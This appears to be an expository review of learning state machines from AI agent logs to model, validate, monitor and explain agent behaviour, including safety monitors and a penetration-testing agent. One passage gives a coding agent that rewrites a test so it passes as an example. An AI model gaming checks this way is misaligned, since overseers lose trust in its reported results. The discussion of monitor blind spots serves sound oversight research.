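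Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that Alergia has an advantage over methods that fit a chain directly to the symbols. Those methods work best when each symbol already contains everything relevant about the past, whereas Alergia can recover some of what the symbols leave out, as hidden states. Their argument is sound for large collections of traces, but with 20 traces per machine, Alergia can recover only the hidden states whose futures differ very strongly.

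More history also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. When Cho's group rebuilt some of their failure-prediction features with two symbols of context, the average AUROC fell by 0.021. They also compared two machines on SWE-agent by giving the same classifier the same kinds of features from each. On held-out runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.805 with features from the machine with one state per symbol and 0.714 with features from Alergia's. They attribute the lower scores to the extra states, which leave fewer observations per state and so make every estimate noisier.

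### What positive examples cannot settle

Both methods learn from logs alone, and Gold's 1967 theorem limits what any such method can guarantee. In Gold's setting, a learner receives valid strings one at a time, in any order, and eventually sees every valid string. After each string, it guesses the rules of the language. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a family that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages recognised by finite-state machines form such a family.

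For example, suppose the learner sees only runs in which the coding agent does one round of EDIT and TEST. It must eventually settle on a limit of one round, since that may be the truth. Runs with two rounds then start to appear, and it must eventually settle on a limit of two, and so on. If the agent has no limit, the learner will keep changing its guess forever. A learner that guesses "no limit" early avoids this, but it will be wrong about an agent that has one.

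Merging is such a jump. In the penetration-testing experiments, the harness stopped every run after 20 turns, but a machine with a loop allows runs of any length. The logs cannot show whether the agent would have stopped by itself, although the harness's settings explain the 20-turn limit.

Gold's result therefore rules out a general method that is guaranteed to find, from logs alone, exactly which traces an agent can produce. Logs can still be enough for a more modest aim, such as building a directly-follows graph. This graph records only which symbols can directly follow which, so positive examples are sufficient once they include every such pair. A learner can also do better if it is given examples of what the agent cannot do, or if it can query the agent directly.

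Using probabilities is another way around the theorem. In Gold's setting, strings can appear in any order and any number of times, so the learner can't infer anything from their frequency. If the runs are instead random samples from a fixed process, never seeing a behaviour is evidence that it is rare or impossible. For example, an agent that gives up in a tenth of its runs is very unlikely to complete 1,000 runs without giving up. Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, proposed algorithms that use random samples to identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic machine that generates them.

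That result assumes that such a machine exists and stays the same while the data are collected, but agent logs often mix several language models, tasks and harness versions. The result also applies only as the data grow without limit. Clark and Thollard (2004) studied how much data state merging needs and found that the amount depends partly on how distinguishable the states are, measured by the largest difference between the probabilities that two states give to any one complete continuation of a run. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, and any particular continuation of that length is extremely improbable from every state, so the differences are tiny and the guarantee would require an enormous number of traces. Alergia may work well with far fewer traces, but the theory does not guarantee that it will.

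### How large the machines are

Cho and colleagues ran several algorithms on the same logs. The table gives the number of states for three of them, with the collections ordered by size. RPNI is a state-merging algorithm from 1992 designed to learn from both positive and negative examples.

| Collection | Traces | One state per symbol | Alergia | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who_and_When (multi-agent tasks) | 184 | 9 | 12 | 971 |
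| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 500 | 8 | 8 | 476 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 800 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 899 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 |
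| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone tasks) | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 382 |

The RPNI column is a poor baseline, although Cho's group use it to report machines up to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's. They gave RPNI no negative examples, and on most collections it reached a two-minute time limit before it had finished merging, so much of the column shows the size of a partly merged prefix tree. Von Berg and Aichernig describe RPNI as greedily accepting every possible merge. With no negative examples to forbid a merge, a standard version should join everything into a single state. EDSM, a close relative, did that in Cho's tests, and its one-state machine accepts any sequence.

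Alergia is a fairer comparison because its designers intended it for positive examples. Its machines match the simpler ones in size on three collections and are up to six times larger on the others. The gap tends to widen with the number of traces and is widest on the three largest collections. This is expected from the formula, because more data shrink the bound and let Alergia detect smaller differences. Cho's group set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which encourages merging, so the default of 0.05 would probably have produced even larger machines.

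Cho's group treat Alergia's extra states as a drawback because many of them separate situations that have the same possible next steps but different probabilities. Those differences may be real, and Alergia is designed to find them, but they may also come from the mix of tasks rather than the agent. WebArena contains shopping sites, forums and maps, and an agent's first few clicks can reveal which kind of site it is on. A large collection also requires many comparisons, some of which will fail by chance.

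*k-Tails*, a method from 1972, merges two nodes if the same sequences of up to $k$ symbols follow both. It ignores probabilities, so one unusual continuation can prevent a merge. On SWE-agent it gave 75 states with $k = 1$ and 333 with $k = 2$.

If a machine has one state per symbol, the trace abstraction fixes its size in advance, so the size gives no information about the agent. An erratic agent and a methodical one get machines of the same size if they use the same symbols. The size of an Alergia machine does depend on behaviour, but also on $\alpha$ and the number of traces. A comparison of two agents by the size of their Alergia machines should therefore use the same number of runs, the same symbols and the same $\alpha$ for both.

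## How far a learned model can be trusted

State merging always produces a machine, whether or not the machine describes the agent well. Judging it takes four separate checks, because a machine can do well on one and badly on another:

1. Can the machine follow traces it did not learn from? The measure is replay fitness on held-out traces.
2. Does it reject sequences that the agent would not produce? The measure, which Cho's group call precision, is the share of deliberately corrupted traces that the machine cannot follow to the end.
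3. Are its probabilities accurate? The usual test compares a prediction, such as how soon runs succeed, with what happened in the logs.
4. Does the current state carry enough history? The test is whether earlier states help to predict the next one.

### Replaying new traces

Cho and colleagues learned each machine from 80% of a collection's traces and replayed the other 20%. Fitness was 0.997 on OSWorld, 0.999 on SWE-agent and 1.000 on the other ten collections. The machines came close to these scores with few training traces, reaching 0.99 with eight on Who_and_When and 240 on SWE-agent. Most held-out traces followed a full sequence of steps that appeared in no training trace, so the machines had not simply memorised their logs.

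High fitness is easy to get. A machine with one state per symbol can follow any trace whose adjacent pairs of symbols all appear in the logs. EDSM's one-state machine accepts any sequence, so its fitness is 1.000 even though it contains no information about the agent.

Fitness also fails to separate successful runs from failed ones, because failing agents mostly take the same steps as successful ones. When Cho and colleagues used fitness alone to predict task failure, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. On tau2-bench, a state machine learned only from successful runs had the same structure as one learned only from failures, so nearly every run has a fitness of 1.0.

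A low fitness score is more informative than a high one. Traces from one collection scored between 0.00 and 0.51 when replayed through another collection's machine. A sudden fall in fitness on new logs is therefore good evidence that the tools or the log format have changed.

### Rejecting wrong traces

Cho and colleagues made wrong traces by picking symbols at random and by shuffling the steps of real traces. Their machines rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. The machine that RPNI learned from WebArena rejected only 25% of the shuffled traces.

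These results rule out a machine that accepts everything, but the tests are easy to pass. The SWE-agent machine has 51 of the 600 transitions that its 25 states and 24 symbols would allow, and it rejects a trace if even one transition is missing. Even a ten-step random sequence has almost no chance of being accepted.

Real traces with a single edit are a harder test. Across seven collections, the machines rejected 93–100% of traces with two neighbouring steps swapped, 90–100% with an extra step, 77–100% with one step replaced and 61–98% with one step deleted. The weak result for deletions matters because skipping a step, such as asking a customer to confirm, is a realistic fault. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, the machine accepted 39% of the traces with a missing step. These machines cannot detect a missing final step because they allow a trace to end in any state.

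Because the logs contain only positive examples, nobody knows for certain which of these altered traces are wrong, and the agent may later produce some that the model rejects. The model can also accept too much. For example, a coding run with 500 rounds of EDIT and TEST would replay perfectly, although no agent in the logs did anything like it.

Cho's group reported their rejection rates alongside precision scores of 0.00 to 0.80 for standard process-mining algorithms. The two are not comparable because precision is calculated differently and measures how much behaviour a model allows beyond what the log contains. A fair comparison would replay the same shuffled traces through both kinds of model.

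### Checking the probabilities

Even when a learned machine has the right transitions, their probabilities can be wrong. In the coding example, two of the ten TEST steps led to a pass, which gave a probability of 0.2. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, attaches an interval to each such estimate. It first adds one imaginary count to every possible next step, a correction called *Laplace smoothing*, so that a transition missing from the logs keeps a small probability. Three states and two endings make five possible next steps, so the estimate for passing is $(2+1)/(10+5)$. This is still 0.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.43.

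More data narrows the intervals, but some more than others. In seven simulated collections, the median interval for a transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide and the widest was 34.

A drawback of smoothing is that it gives the coding agent a 1 in 15 chance of searching straight after a test, which never happened in the logs. Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard adds the imaginary counts only to moves that domain experts consider possible. Cho's filter, by contrast, deletes most arrows that appear only once, so the choice of method largely determines what a model shows about rare events.

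To test the probabilities together, TraceToChain uses the chain to calculate what share of successful runs should have succeeded by each step. It then compares this curve with the actual curve for successful runs in the logs, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest vertical gap between the two. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning that chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

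For the coding agent, the chain predicts that 30% of successful runs pass at the first TEST, 51% by the second, 66% by the third and 76% by the fourth. One of the two successful runs passed at the first TEST and the other at the fourth, so the observed shares are 50%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The largest gap between predicted and observed shares is 24 percentage points. With only two successful runs, a chain fails this check only if the gap exceeds about 84 points, so almost any chain would pass.

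A safety monitor's probabilities need to be *calibrated*. Of the moments when it predicts a 70% chance of staying safe, about 70% should turn out safe. Wang and colleagues call their estimates well calibrated, but they support this only with an example. In a difficult left turn, the predicted collision risk for a slow car rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. The risk should rise in this case, but a calibration check would compare these figures with how often the car crashed. The monitor's false alarms give some reason for doubt. With the alarm threshold set at a 0.3 predicted chance of staying safe, it flagged none of the safe driving runs, but it flagged 75% of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned model.

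### Checking the history

To test whether one state of memory is enough, TraceToChain fits a second chain in which the next step depends on the last two states. The larger chain has more probabilities to adjust, so it always fits the traces at least as well. The comparison therefore uses the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which penalises extra parameters:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2-\ell_1) + 2(k_2-k_1).$$

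Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two chains' log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the probability each assigns to the traces), and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of free probabilities. A positive result favours the simpler chain. With five states and two endings, the simpler chain has $5 \times 6 = 30$ free probabilities and the larger one has up to $25 \times 6 = 150$. With all 150, the larger chain is preferred only if its log-likelihood is more than 120 higher.

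TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both the AIC test and the success-time test, because each can miss problems the other detects. Tran-Truong and Le simulated 15 collections of traces from a process with two steps of memory. The AIC test rejected all of the fitted chains, but the success-time test rejected none. On 30 collections from a process with one step of memory, every chain passed both tests.

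The success-time test can also detect errors that AIC misses. Suppose that half of a coding agent's runs pass each test with probability 0.5, the other half are stuck and never pass, and the harness stops any run that has not passed after ten tests. About 44% of runs pass within three tests, but a chain with a single TEST state pools both kinds of run and predicts 21%. AIC cannot detect this error because EDIT comes before every TEST, so remembering the state before the current one adds no information. The success-time test can detect it because half of the successful runs pass at the first test, while the chain predicts that only 17% of them will.

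Both tests tend to accept when data are scarce. With few traces, the gap in success times is rarely significant, and the larger chain's better fit rarely outweighs the AIC penalty. A pass on 20 traces is therefore weak evidence, as is an Alergia merge based on so little data.

Real agent runs give some evidence that an agent's next state depends on more than its current one. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, from debugging code to writing to clients, and collected 357 traces with 2,947 steps. They assigned each step one of five risk levels using fixed rules, with a language model for unclear cases. Predictions of the next level were right 75.3% of the time from the current level alone, 81.6% from the last two levels and 83.6% from the last three. A chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that the next level depends only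 on the current one ($p < 0.001$).

The chain would probably also fail TraceToChain's AIC test. The second level raised the average log-likelihood per step from −0.631 to −0.546. Over the 2,375 training transitions, that would add about 200 to the total log-likelihood, for at most 80 extra probabilities. One step of memory also seems too little for the SWE-agent logs, where the symbol before last removed about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty.

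Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler chain anyway, because a version of their safety monitor with two levels of memory caught the same share of violations and had the same false-alarm rate as the simpler one on 72 test traces. The test was small, but it shows that missing history can matter for one prediction and not for another. When a chain fails a memory test, it makes sense to check the prediction one needs on held-out traces before giving up on the chain.

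### TraceToChain's results on held-out traces

The main validation in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses synthetic traces rather than recorded agent runs. It covers seven agent frameworks, including ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. For each framework, Tran-Truong and Le set up a Markov chain with states modelled on MAST, a published catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. They sampled 400 traces from the chain, added slight noise to the features, trained TraceToChain on 200 of them and kept the other 200 for testing.

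All seven learned chains passed. Each chain's largest gap between predicted and observed success times was between 0.017 and 0.047, and the lowest p-value was 0.78. Tran-Truong and Le also compared the share of all runs that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The predicted and observed shares never differed by more than 0.053, and the median of the seven chains' largest differences was 0.048. With 200 test runs, chance can easily move an observed share by 0.05, so even the true chain might have matched the data no more closely.

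The experiment shows that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain from noisy data when one exists, but it cannot show that real agents behave like Markov chains, because it was set up so that this assumption held. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this limit and leave tests on real coding and customer-service traces to future work. The public MAST data lack the step-by-step features that their method needs.

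### How many traces are enough

The simplest question about sample size is whether the logs contain a given behaviour at all. The formula for missing arrows, $(1-p)^n$, answers it for a branch that a share $p$ of runs take. Setting it to 0.05 gives the rarest branch that $n$ runs will reveal with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applied this rule to 290 runs of a calculator agent. The table gives the result for this study and three others.

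| Runs | Rarest branch revealed with 95% confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% of runs | Each ATLAS machine |
| 30 | 9.5% | Each ProbGuard model |
| 290 | 1.0% | The calculator agent |
| 1,600 | 0.2% | SWE-agent training traces |

These limits are worse for choices that arise only in some runs. Of the calculator agent's 290 runs, 122 reached one decision point, so branches taken there less than about 2.4% of the time could go unseen.

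Measuring how often a branch occurs takes more data than seeing it once. It takes 299 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs, but about 1,500 to measure its frequency to within half a percentage point. Runs on the same task tend to be similar, so they add less information than independent ones. Cho and colleagues found that this similarity raised the number of traces they needed by about 11% on average.

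Wang and colleagues calculated how many traces would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a model's predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For a single prediction, such as whether a car will break a particular traffic law, the driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces. The lower figure matches the Hoeffding bound for estimating a single proportion, $\ln(2/0.05)/(2 \times 0.1^2) \approx 184.4$, rounded up.

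A stronger guarantee would cover every property a user could state in the monitor's specification language. For household agents, this guarantee takes between 530 and 100,000 traces, depending on the task. For self-driving cars, the number is too large to be practical. The driving models stay in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and move to another with a probability below 0.00001 per time step, so tiny errors in these probabilities have large effects. Suppose a state leads to a crash and to a safe arrival with a probability of 0.00001 each, so that half of all runs crash. If the model estimates the crash probability as 0.00002 instead, it predicts that two-thirds of runs will crash.

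Wang and colleagues learned each of their models from 30 traces, far fewer than either bound requires. With 30 traces, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the error in a single proportion is at most 0.25. They used so few to see whether the monitor would give useful warnings with realistic amounts of data, and they do not present the models as certified. Their results are therefore evidence of how the monitor performed in those tests, and the guarantees apply only to models learned from many more traces.

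### What more traces cannot fix

Sample-size bounds limit only the error that comes from having seen too few runs. They assume that the symbols are adequate and that future runs will come from the same process as the logs.

If the symbols are inadequate, more data make the model's estimates more precise but don't correct the error. The chain that pooled stuck runs with healthy ones would still predict 21% instead of 44% after a million traces. The success times reveal the error in that case, but often nothing in the abstracted data does. ProbGuard's stove model could replay every held-out trace and predict every symbol well while the agent kept leaving a tap on, because the abstraction removes that information from the held-out traces too. Finding such omissions requires reading some of the raw logs.

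Traces collected before a change of language model or harness are samples from a different process. Cho and colleagues measured the effect of changing the language model on tau2-bench. Replay fitness hardly fell, as noted earlier, but the average AUROC for failure prediction dropped from 0.877 on the language model whose traces trained the predictor to 0.786 on the others. For the worst pair it was 0.54, little better than guessing. After such a change, an auditor therefore needs to compare transition counts as well as fitness on fresh traces. Wang and colleagues do not update ProbGuard's models once monitoring begins and list online updating as future work.

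The logs may also lack the situations that matter. All 290 runs of the calculator agent used the same sum, so the 1% limit applies only to that sum. ProbGuard's learner draws its inputs uniformly by default, and its guarantee covers that mix, which may differ from what users ask for. Attackers are a harder case because they do not choose inputs at random. A branch taken by one ordinary run in 10,000 will probably be missing from a thousand traces, but an attacker who finds the right input may be able to trigger it every time.

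## Explaining an agent's behaviour to people

Someone who watches the coding agent fail a test and edit the same file again might ask four different questions:

- What does the agent usually do after a failed test?
- How does it get from a bug report to a passing test?
- Why did it edit that file again?
- What would it have done if the error had been different?

A learned state machine can answer the first two questions. In the chain from Runs A, B and C, the agent edits again after seven of the eight failed tests, and its route to a pass goes from SEARCH through one or more rounds of EDIT and TEST. The third question asks for a reason, which the chain can't give because it contains only frequencies. The fourth is a *counterfactual*, a question about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. The chain can help answer it only if the other error came up in other runs and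 the symbols record the difference. Even then, it shows what the agent did in those runs, which may have differed in other ways.

### A penetration-testing agent

The ATLAS study is the fullest attempt so far to explain a language-model agent with a learned state machine. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned a separate Markov chain for each vulnerable machine from the agent's 20 runs on it. Their worked example is Scenario 3, an easy target where a configuration mistake lets an ordinary user act as an administrator. The agent succeeds when it gains administrator rights.

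A security analyst who reads one successful run can see how the agent got in. It checked its privileges, found the mistake and used it. The group list three things the analyst cannot learn from a single run: whether this approach always works, which observations affect the agent's decisions, and why the agent checked its identity when it already had the information it needed.

According to the chain, the agent usually starts by gathering information about its user account or by checking its privileges. After looking at the account, it either checks its privileges or issues a malformed command, an error that recurs across runs. Once it has found the exploitable setting, it gains administrator rights in the next step 30% of the time and otherwise explores further before it succeeds.

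A reader can therefore use the chain to judge fairly well whether the attack always works. Every observed path ends in success, although 20 successes out of 20 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The evidence about which observations matter is weaker. Success follows the privilege check within two steps with a probability of 0.4, and Lopez-Miguel's group infer from this that the check's output is likely to be important. That is plausible, but the chain shows only that success often follows the check. An experimenter could test whether the output affects the agent's decision by restarting the agent from the same point with the output hidden or changed.

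The group write that they do not know exactly why the agent checked its identity, and can say only that it makes inefficient choices more often than not. Even that is partly an interpretation, because a language model labelled the setting as exploitable after reading the whole run. The agent may not have recognised this at the time, or it may have been making sure before it acted. The percentages are also rough. If each run reached this point once, 30% is 6 runs out of 20, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%.

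### Making the machine small enough to read

Scenario 3 is simple, and the published diagram shows only part of its chain. The chains for Scenarios 2 and 13 have 57 and 41 states, which is a lot to take in from a drawing. Much of this detail comes from the agent looking around before it finds anything useful. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it.

One way to simplify the model is to keep only the paths from the start to a success state. A program deletes every state that isn't on one of these paths, then removes the loops. The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, a diagram in which following the arrows never leads back to an earlier state. For Scenario 2, the graph has 7 states and includes all the shortest paths to success. It shows that the agent always explores first and that the crucial step is reading a record of earlier commands.

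For the coding agent, the same method gives the sequence SEARCH, EDIT, TEST, passed. This explains well how the agent succeeds, and it matches Run A exactly. But it describes the agent's usual behaviour poorly, because it omits the 70% of tests that lead to another edit and the third of runs that fail.

If a task needs a lot of exploration, even the acyclic graph may be large. The alternative is to prune and collapse the chain:

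1. In each state, keep only the $k$ most likely arrows.
2. Delete every state from which success is now out of reach.
3. Find each group of states in which every state can be reached from every other, known as a *strongly connected component*, and merge the group into one state.

With $k = 2$, the coding agent's TEST state keeps its arrows to EDIT and "passed" and loses the one to "gave up". EDIT and TEST still form a loop, so they merge, leaving SEARCH, then a combined editing and testing state, then "passed". With $k = 1$, TEST keeps only its arrow back to EDIT. No other state can then reach "passed", so the second step deletes every state except "passed". The choice of $k$ can therefore determine whether an explanation exists, and an unusual route to success is easily lost.

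For Scenario 13, pruning and collapsing reduced 41 states to 7. Two of the 7 are merged groups, one of 2 states and one of 11, made up mainly of exploration. The 7 states therefore represent 18 of the original 41, and the program deleted the other 23.

Lopez-Miguel et al. warn that merging states into groups can hide an important step. In Scenario 13, reading one particular file matters for success. That step has its own state in the small diagram, but it also occurs inside one of the merged groups. If it had occurred only there, a reader would have seen a block of exploration followed by success, without seeing the step that mattered. One safeguard would be to compare, for each state in a group, the success rates of runs that visited it and runs that did not, and to keep the state separate if the difference is large.

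Both methods work backwards from success, so neither diagram shows how the agent fails. To show that, the same procedures could start from a failure label instead.

### Policy graphs and intentions

Policy graphs, which separate the agent's choices from the environment's responses, developed from earlier attempts to answer people's questions about robots. Hayes and Shah's version describes each situation with yes-or-no predicates and answers a question about an action by listing the conditions under which the agent takes it. For example, a robot might explain that it moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part.

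Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, objected that this method covers what the agent does but not why. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make the related point that a list of conditions shows what prompted an action, but people usually want to know its purpose. For example, a cook asked why they put a pot on the hob would say they are making pasta, not that the pot was full and the hob was free.

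The intention-aware version of the policy graph adds goals. A person first proposes some *desires* that the agent might have. Each desire $d$ consists of an action $a_d$ and the situations in which taking it would fulfil the desire, such as delivering soup when the agent is holding soup at the serving counter. The *intention* in situation $s$ is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

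$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last situation in } p).$$

The sum covers every path $p$ from $s$ to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire, and $P(p)$ is the probability of following that path. The person also sets a *commitment threshold* $C$, and the program attributes an intention to the agent only where $I_d(s)$ is at least $C$.

Suppose the coding agent's proposed desire is to pass the tests. The chance of eventually passing is 67% from each of SEARCH, EDIT and TEST. If $C$ is 0.5, the program reports at every step that the agent intends to pass, and is wrong in a third of runs. If $C$ is 0.7, the program never reports an intention.

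The threshold for attributing an intention to an agent involves a trade-off between how often an explanation is available and how reliable it is. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure *interpretability* as the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention, and *reliability* as the average probability that it fulfils an attributed intention. They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make soup in a shared kitchen, with graphs built from 1,500 episodes. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with an average probability of 91%. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time.

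Neither measure is enough alone. An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability, but only in situations that made up less than 0.1% of its time. Interpretability here measures how often the program can give an answer. The evaluation involved no people, so it did not test human understanding.

Some of the answers are more useful than others. In one situation, the graph gave an 82% chance that the agent would serve soup and listed the steps: collect the soup, move right, move down, deliver. That plan is easy to follow. The explanation of why the agent collected the soup is less useful, because it says only that doing so had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01, or one percentage point, in the intention to serve.

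Another example shows that a more predictable graph can be a worse explanation. An agent at a traffic light gets a reward for going up on green, which is rare, and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes left on yellow and picks any direction except up on red. A graph that merges green with yellow leaves less uncertainty about the agent's next action than one that merges red with yellow, but it hides the only situation where the agent can earn a reward.

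Gimenez-Abalos's group say that policy graphs cannot answer counterfactual questions, because doing so takes a causal model as well as statistics. The nearest substitute is to compare the expected effects of the agent's action with those of the alternative. This works badly if the agent rarely took the alternative in that situation, and not at all if it never did.

### State machines from game-playing networks

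Researchers also extracted state machines from *recurrent* neural networks that play video games. A recurrent network carries a memory, stored as a long list of numbers, from one step to the next. Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained small additional networks to compress the memory and the observations into a limited set of discrete values, then inserted them into the original network, changing its behaviour as little as possible. Each distinct memory value becomes a state with an action attached, which makes the result a *Moore machine*. Unlike learning from logs, this method requires access to the network.

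A standard algorithm then reduced each machine to the fewest states that would produce the same actions. The reduced machines showed that the Pong agent did not need its memory and that the Bowling agent ignored the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it hard to learn much more from such small machines. A single state could cover screens that looked quite different to a person, because the algorithm preserves the agent's actions but doesn't take account of what a state means. They went back to the full machines, which had up to about 2,500 states, and simplified only the drawing, for example by showing a long unbranched sequence as a single arrow. This left mainly *decision points*, states in which the next move depended on the screen.

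A decision point can look like strategy without affecting how well the agent plays. Earlier researchers had mapped which parts of the screen influenced an agent's choices. Danesh's group tested whether the choices mattered by deleting all but one of the branches at a decision point and running the agent again. In one version of the Space Invaders agent, they removed all 102 decision points and the score stayed at 1,820. The agents for all seven Atari games could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen and score at least as well as before, because the games were deterministic and the same moves always had the same effects. By contrast, in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

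### Whether a summary of behaviour is an explanation

An accurate summary of behaviour arguably explains it. Someone who asks why Run C went on for so long can learn from the chain that this agent usually edits again after a failed test, so nothing unusual happened until it gave up. Readers can also use the chain to make predictions, such as the 44% pass rate with a limit of three tests. People often explain each other's behaviour by summarising it, for example by saying that a colleague missed the start of a meeting because he is always late.

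The reply is that this explanation only restates the pattern. Someone who wanted to know why the colleague was late today will now want to know why he is always late. Similarly, learning that the penetration-testing agent explores further in 70% of cases does not tell us why it does so in any of them.

The difference between summarising behaviour and explaining its cause matters when the agent or its prompt changes. Two agents could both produce the Scenario 3 chain, one checking its identity because its prompt tells it to confirm its position before acting, and the other because it has misread the output of the privilege check. Deleting the instruction would speed up the first agent but not the second, and the chain doesn't show which is which. A summary is therefore enough to predict what the same agent will do under the same conditions, but fixing the agent or predicting its behaviour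 with a new prompt requires knowing the cause.

Adding desires to a policy graph does not fully solve this, because a person proposes the desires and an action can serve more than one. A coding agent that repairs a bug and one that rewrites the test so that it passes both make the test more likely to pass. If both actions have the symbol EDIT, the graph would attribute the same intention to both agents. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent is risky, but they argue that it is practical and that their measures at least test each attribution against many observations.

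Experiments are a better way to find causes, as the Atari results show, and a behavioural model can help to choose them. Near the end of one Overcooked run, the intention graph picked out a stretch in which an agent holding soup kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter instead of delivering the soup. Gimenez-Abalos's group suggest that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while holding soup. The graph supports part of this explanation, since the situation was missing from its data. The rest is a guess that they could test by placing the agent in the same position with and without the onion.

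The agent itself may also provide reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often gives a reason for a particular step, which a chain never does. But the stated reason may not be what produced the action, and some models don't write out their reasoning. The agent in the ATLAS study used a language model in non-reasoning mode.

A model learned from an agent's actions does not depend on what the agent writes about itself, so people can use it to check the agent's explanations. Suppose a coding agent writes that it is giving up because the same error keeps coming back. If the model shows that the agent gives up just as often after new errors, the stated reason is doubtful. If the agent gives up mostly after repeated errors, the reason fits its behaviour but may still be wrong.

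### What people understand

Few researchers have tested the common assumption that people can read formal models of behaviour. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested the specifications on anyone except the paper's own authors. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies of the ATLAS machines but have not reported any. The evidence therefore comes from related kinds of display.

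Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of a state machine as an explanation, in *DeepSeer*. Their tool builds a 40-state machine from a recurrent network that classifies text, and shows the machine as a diagram. They gave 28 graduate students either DeepSeer or LIME, a popular tool that scores how much each word contributed to a classification. The students had 30 minutes to study a network and 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes. The 14 who used DeepSeer made 53 correct observations about the network's behaviour, compared with 21 from the LIME group. The DeepSeer users also gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations for the five mistakes, while the LIME users gave 1.9.

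These differences are large, but the diagram may not have caused them. DeepSeer also listed common text patterns and coloured each word by the network's prediction at that point, while LIME explains only one classification at a time. All 14 DeepSeer users found the word-by-word predictions useful, and 11 found the diagram useful. The DeepSeer users also reported more mental effort than the LIME group. The network was a classifier, so the state machine modelled how the network processes a sentence, not how an agent acts in an environment.

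Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started from a state model of agents' behaviour. For three simulated rescue robots, the model had 63 states and 577 transitions. They considered models with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people, so they extracted the most likely sequence of completed tasks and showed that as a small chart instead. Each of 116 participants answered two questions using a chart and two using an animation of the same sequence. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with the animation.

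The same participants also read written answers to questions such as when a robot rescues a victim. They got 5.2 out of 6 questions right when the answers were limited to the relevant robots and conditions, and 2.3 when the answers were unfiltered. Both results favour short, selective displays over complete ones. However, the questions mostly tested whether people could apply an explanation they had just read, which is easier than predicting what the robots would do in an unfamiliar situation.

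Siu and colleagues gave 62 participants a harder task. The participants read rules for playing capture the flag, written in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. They then decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

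Participants were usually right about valid rules, but when the rules allowed a losing plan, they usually missed it. Most of the errors were of this worrying kind. The researchers suggest that people may stop looking once they find a plan that wins. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, also found common misreadings of a similar logic among students and researchers trained in it.

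A diagram of a state machine may be easier to follow than temporal-logic rules, but some questions about the machine have the same form as those rules. For example, to decide whether an agent could ever delete a file without first making a backup, a reader must check every path through the machine. A program can search all the paths, so it makes sense to have software answer such questions and use the diagram to show the result.

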